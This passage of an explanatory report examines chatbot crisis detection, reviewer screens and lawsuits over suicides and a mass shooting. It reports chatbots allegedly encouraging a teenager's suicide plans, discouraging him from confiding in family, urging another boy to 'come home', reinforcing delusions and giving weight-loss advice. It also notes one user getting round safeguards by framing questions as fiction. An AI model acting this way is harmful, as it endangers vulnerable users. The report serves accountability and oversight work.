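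Reviewers can understand some alerts only if they know what the user said in earlier conversations. "I've found someone to take the dog" seems ordinary unless the user spent the previous month describing the dog as her only reason to live. The software could show both remarks with their dates and a line on what has changed. A reviewer with three minutes would probably not find them in a full transcript. To do this, companies would have to keep and search old conversations, which users may not want.

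A reviewer also needs to know what the software could not determine. A note such as "Possible quotation, no earlier conversation available" is more useful than a score with two decimal places. The software could also show how often similar alerts are correct. But a reviewer who knows that seven in eight alerts are false, and who reviews 140 in a seven-hour shift, may start to dismiss the 17 or so that are real. A company could check for this by adding test cases with known answers to the queue.

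A paragraph of the model's stated reasons deserves less space on the screen. It takes time to read, may not reflect what caused the alert, and can make a false alarm more convincing. The quotation, the change and the uncertainty would fit in a few lines:

- **Tonight, 23:40:** "I've found someone to take the dog."
- **Three weeks ago:** "She's the only reason I'm still here."
- **Unclear:** whether she has a plan, and whether anyone is with her.

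With this information, a reviewer could quickly decide to get in touch. She still could not assess the software's training data or validation studies, which is consistent with the FDA's view that software for time-critical decisions cannot meet the agency's test for independent review.

### What can wait until later

Information on the reviewer's screen cannot help people the software missed, because they never appear there. In the example, the medium threshold misses 150 people among nearly 989,000 users without an alert, so random checks of those users would seldom find one of the 150. The company could instead sample conversations that scored just below the threshold.

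This work can be done outside a crisis, so the people doing it can ask for much more detail. They can compare different thresholds, measure how many cases each one misses, and check whether error rates are higher for teenagers or for people who write in slang. They also need the log of each alert, including its score, the threshold at the time, and how long the reviewer spent on it.

Harris and colleagues measured REACH VET's errors by recalculating patients' risk scores from old health records and comparing them with later deaths and attempts. A chatbot company, by contrast, seldom learns what happened to a user who stopped writing. It can see from its logs that a reviewer dismissed an alert after 40 seconds, but without information from the family, a hospital or a coroner, it may never learn whether the reviewer was right.

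## What went wrong in the known incidents, and whether explanation would have helped

The public learns most about a chatbot's failures when someone sues. Complaints, rulings and company replies describe what the software detected and what staff did about it, which companies rarely publish otherwise. However, a complaint contains only one side's allegations, and most of the cases below have never reached a trial.

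Four kinds of failure recur. Software may not detect that someone is in danger, or it may detect the danger without anyone taking effective action. A company may change a product without telling the people who rely on it. Users or their parents may be misled about what the product is and how safe it is.

The main cases all involve chatbots that talked directly to the public. Errors in triage or clinician-facing software are less likely to become court cases, because a patient who waited too long for an appointment may never find out that software rated him.

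### Tessa: new software under an old name

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, offered a chatbot called Tessa on its website. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis had helped design it to deliver a short course on preventing eating disorders, using replies that people had written in advance. In a randomised trial of 700 women, those who used the chatbot became less worried about their weight and shape than those who did not.

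In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had had an eating disorder, reported that Tessa, a chatbot offered by the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), had advised her to lose weight and count calories. That advice can make an eating disorder worse. NEDA took the chatbot offline within days. Cass, the company that ran the software, said it had added a generative AI feature during an upgrade. NEDA's chief executive said Cass had never told the charity about the change and that the charity would not have approved it. Cass's chief executive replied that NEDA's contract covered the change.

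Anyone who knew about eating disorders could see that the advice was wrong, so explaining how the software produced it would have added little. NEDA needed notice of the upgrade and a description of what it would change. It could then have refused the new feature or asked clinicians to test it with typical questions first. After the upgrade, the trial was not good evidence for the product, because the women in it had used a version that could give only prewritten replies.

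Afterwards, NEDA could also have used a dated list of versions to work out who had talked to the altered chatbot and warn them.

### Character.AI: a companion that was not a person

Character.AI let people talk to AI characters, many of them created by other users. The company offered it for entertainment and companionship, not treatment. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, became deeply attached to a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character. He died by suicide in February 2024, and his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October.

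Garcia alleged that the company designed its characters to seem like real people and that some posed as therapists. The app displayed a notice that everything the characters said was made up. If her son read it, it does not seem to have weakened his attachment.

The company argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the claims, and that product liability law does not apply to services or ideas. Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed and rejected the free speech defence at that stage, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports. According to Rinkerman's *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* (2026), Conway treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in its design, but not where they concerned the ideas its characters expressed.

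Conway also accepted that Garcia had stated a claim for failure to warn. Garcia had alleged that she would have kept her son off the app and sought more help for him if she had known the dangers. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish what had happened. A clear warning to parents might have changed the outcome, although Garcia's son found a way around it when his parents once took his phone away.

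The conversations also show how software can miss a danger. In passages Rinkerman quotes from the court's opinion, the boy promises to keep living and to try to get back to the character. In a later conversation, shortly before his death, he wrote about coming home to her, and the character encouraged him. A remark about coming home sounds harmless by itself, so software that scored each message separately would probably have missed it. To find such failures, the company would have had to test its software on long conversations, including role-play.

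The parties announced a settlement on 7 January 2026, on largely undisclosed terms. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and is looking for a buyer, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Anyone who investigates another death linked to the app will need its old conversations and version records to survive the sale.

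In October 2026, eight states made similar allegations about ChatGPT, accusing OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, particularly to parents, and of falsely presenting ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable" (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). No trial has tested these allegations. If they are correct, the remedy is accurate advertising and honest warnings, which do not require explaining how ChatGPT produced any particular reply.

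### Adam Raine: repeated flags

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2024 and later told it about his suicidal thoughts. He died by suicide in April 2025. His parents found the conversations on his phone and sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his plans and discouraged him from confiding in his family.

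The parents allege in their complaint that OpenAI's software scored their son's messages for signs of self-harm and flagged 377 of them, 23 with more than 90% confidence. They say the company's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them (Fortune, 2025). In an amended complaint, they added that OpenAI had weakened its rules for handling such conversations before it released GPT-4o, the model their son used.

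OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In its court filing, it said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI also argues that he got around its safeguards by pretending to ask about a fictional character, and broke its terms of use.

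The hundred referrals help OpenAI's defence, but they also suggest that ChatGPT detected the danger many times and kept repeating a response that was not working. If the parents are right that the company did nothing about the flags, nobody would have read an explanation of why one message scored above 90%. A rule that sent repeated flags to a trained person, who could contact the parents, would have been more likely to help.

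Ending the conversations might have protected him, or it might have left him feeling abandoned. Whether OpenAI removed a safeguard is easier to settle. The company would need to produce ChatGPT's instructions from each date and the reasons staff gave for changing them.

The case is still open. In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated it with 11 others against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) notes that the request for coordination described eight of the cases, five of which concerned deaths, including those of two minors. Lawyers who filed four more suits in October expect them to join the same proceeding.

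### Tumbler Ridge: a banned user who came back

The best documented case from 2026 concerns violence against other people. In February, according to the authorities, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, then five students and a teacher at a school, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety in Canadian mass shooting* (Bond, 2026) reports that, according to one lawsuit, automated systems had flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning".

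OpenAI described its review in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. After the software detected the account, human reviewers considered whether she had broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police. They did not find "credible and imminent planning" that met the company's threshold for a referral. She then opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the shooting.

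The victims' lawyers dispute this account. In the April lawsuits they alleged that a safety team had urged management to notify the authorities, according to Michigan Public (2026). Thirty more complaints followed in September. These newly alleged that public relations officials had overruled the team, and named Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, as the likely decision-maker. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told NPR it was "absolutely false" that Lehane took part, and denied that public relations had influenced the decision. Newsday reports that Altman has apologised to the town because the company did not alert the police.

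On both accounts, people at OpenAI read the conversations and understood that they were about violence, so clearer reasons from the software would probably have made little difference. The two sides disagree about how serious the reviewers thought the threat was and who made the final decision. A dated record of each reviewer's recommendation, the rule then in force and the name of whoever decided could settle much of this.

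OpenAI has since lowered its threshold for reporting accounts to police. It told the Canadian government that it would have reported the shooter's account under its new protocol, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police in hindsight*. Global News asked exactly when the company made the changes, after receiving no answer to similar questions earlier. If the new protocol was in force before the shooting, staff could have used it to re-examine accounts they had already banned.

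A legal duty to call the police would address the failure most directly. CIPPIC, a technology law clinic at the University of Ottawa, points out that restricting access to chatbots does not settle what companies must do when they detect alarming behaviour. But Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, argues that companies should be more open about how they handle such cases, not refer more of them to the police. His concern for privacy is reasonable, since a low threshold for reporting would send the police to many people who pose no danger.

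One intermediate option is to let Canadian experts assess flagged conversations and decide whether the police should know. CIPPIC described talks about this after Solomon met Altman. Another is to require companies to check whether someone they banned for planning violence has opened another account. Nobody can say whether a call to the police in June 2025 would have prevented the shooting, but it would at least have passed the decision to people who could visit her home.

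### What each failure calls for

Explanations of single outputs would have done little in these cases. The entries below assume that the main allegations are true.

| Failure | Example | Would reasons for a single output have helped? | More useful measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger not recognised | The last conversation in the Garcia case | No, because there was no alert to explain | Tests on long conversations, and logs that reveal missed cases |
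| Danger recognised, too little done | Raine and Tumbler Ridge | Very little | A duty to act, and a record of who decided what |
| Unannounced change | Tessa | No, because the advice was visibly wrong | Notice before the change, new tests and a version history |
| Users or parents misled | The claims by Garcia and the eight states | No | Accurate marketing, and warnings that parents will see |

Giving reasons could even make the last problem worse. If a lonely boy had asked a companion chatbot why it told him to come home, it might well have answered that it loved him.

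A model's explanations of its own replies would not be much better as evidence after a death. An investigator who asked ChatGPT why it had discouraged a teenager from talking to his mother would get newly generated text, possibly from a different model. The original conversation and the instructions the model had received would be far more reliable.

Explanations of single outputs remain more useful to a clinician who has only a report to go on, or to a reviewer who has only minutes to judge an alert. The reviewers at OpenAI, however, could apparently read the conversations, and the dispute is about what they should have done next.

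### Who gets to see the logs

The Raines had their son's phone, so they could read what ChatGPT had written to him. Other families have had more trouble getting chat records. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Connecticut. His family alleges that ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions. Adams's estate also alleges that OpenAI refused to provide his full chat history, leaving the estate with only the parts he had posted online.

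Soelberg's estate has brought a separate federal case. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss it because of the related state lawsuit, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg declined to dismiss or pause the case, as Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports. He did not decide whether ChatGPT contributed to the deaths.

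A complete chat history shows what the user and the chatbot wrote, but an investigator also needs the risk scores, the threshold for an alert, the developer's hidden instructions and the reviewers' notes, which only the company has. American plaintiffs can demand these records through discovery, the exchange of evidence before a trial, but this is slow and expensive, and a family that cannot find a lawyer will not obtain them.

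Britain has a more direct route when a child dies. Under the Online Safety Act, a coroner investigating the death can ask Ofcom, the communications regulator, to obtain information from an online service the child used. As passed in 2023, the Act mainly covered search engines and services where users share content with each other, so a chatbot that only talked privately to one person could fall outside it.

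Both sides in a lawsuit can also quote logs selectively. The Raines' complaint reproduces some of ChatGPT's worst replies, while OpenAI maintains that the full chat history supports its defence. The company filed the transcripts under seal, so outsiders cannot check either account. Keeping them sealed is defensible, because a teenager's death should not make his most private messages public. A coroner or regulator could read them in confidence and publish only the findings.

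### Why lawsuits are a poor sample

Before the new Tumbler Ridge complaints in September, NPR had counted more than 30 lawsuits against AI companies over suicides, shootings and other harms to chatbot users or their victims. Most concerned ChatGPT, but ChatGPT also has far more users than most of its competitors, so the count does not show that it is more dangerous.

The known incidents also cannot show whether chatbots increase the number of suicides. About 14 in every 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year. If 100 million Americans used a chatbot that had no effect on suicide, about 14,000 of them would still die by suicide each year. Many would have left behind chatbot conversations about their despair, some containing terrible replies. To find out whether the chatbot raised or lowered the risk, researchers would need to compare similar people who did and did not use it.

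The known incidents also tend to leave out cases where a chatbot helped. A person who put away a bottle of pills after a chatbot persuaded her to phone her sister has no reason to sue. Many harmful cases never come to light either, because the user deleted the conversation, the family could not unlock the phone, or nobody thought to look.

Clinical software is even less visible. A bereaved mother may find her son's conversations with ChatGPT, but she is unlikely to find the risk score that an intake tool gave him. The clinician may not suspect the software either, especially if the reasons it gave seemed sensible.

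Individual cases can prove that a particular failure is possible. OpenAI has confirmed that a user it had banned returned with a second account. That one case is enough to justify checking for others, but it doesn't show how often this happens, which systematic reporting is supposed to measure.

### How incidents reach a regulator

American manufacturers of medical devices must tell the FDA within 30 days of learning that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. They must also report malfunctions that would be likely to cause or contribute to such harm if they happened again. Hospitals and many other treatment facilities also have reporting duties, though doctors' offices do not. Patients and clinicians can report voluntarily.

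The FDA publishes many of these reports in a searchable database called MAUDE. A report does not prove that the device caused the harm, and failure rates cannot be calculated from the database, because many incidents go unreported and nobody records how often people use each device. But a strange rating at one clinic looks more serious if three other clinics have reported the same thing.

Exempt decision support is not a device, so these rules do not apply to it. As a result, a developer that gives clinicians enough information to check its recommendations can avoid both FDA review and the duty to report what happens when clinicians check them poorly.

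Britain requires makers of medical devices to report serious incidents to the MHRA, and it strengthened its rules on 16 June 2025. The regulator has since added mental health examples to its guidance, which MHRA's *Report on Adverse Event (AE) reporting in digital mental health technologies (DMHTs)* (2025) summarises. One example is a therapy chatbot that enables suicidal thoughts or delusions. Another is an incorrect AI assessment that leads to a misdiagnosis or the wrong treatment. This could include a falsely reassuring rating from a triage tool.

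Reporting works only if someone connects the harm to the software. If the bereaved man in the invented intake case died while waiting for his appointment, his family could not report the chatbot's rating unless they knew it existed. Telling patients that software will assess their answers therefore helps with reporting as well as consent. *Regulating and Evaluating Digital Mental Health Technologies (DMHTs)* (MHRA, 2025) states that the agency has published research into what prevents people from identifying and reporting harm.

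Researchers do not always record harm well either. The MHRA cites a review that found only 26% of trials of digital mental health products reported adverse events in their main results. So a company could have a published trial of its product and still know little about whom it harmed.

The largest gap concerns products that are not medical devices, including most general-purpose chatbots, because device law does not require their makers to report a death. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told NPR that "the only people looking at safety systems" are those who profit from them. Journalists and volunteers fill part of the gap. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, has a copy of OpenAI's letter to the Canadian government about Tumbler Ridge. But its operators cannot require a company to disclose anything, and OpenAI wrote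 the letter because a minister demanded answers after eight people had been killed.

Suppose two teenagers in Manchester describe the same suicide plan, one to a therapy app sold as a medical device and the other to a general-purpose chatbot. Both receive replies encouraging the plan, and both end up in intensive care. Once the app's maker learns of the incident, it must report it to the MHRA. The chatbot's maker has no such duty under device law, even if its own software flagged the conversation at the time.
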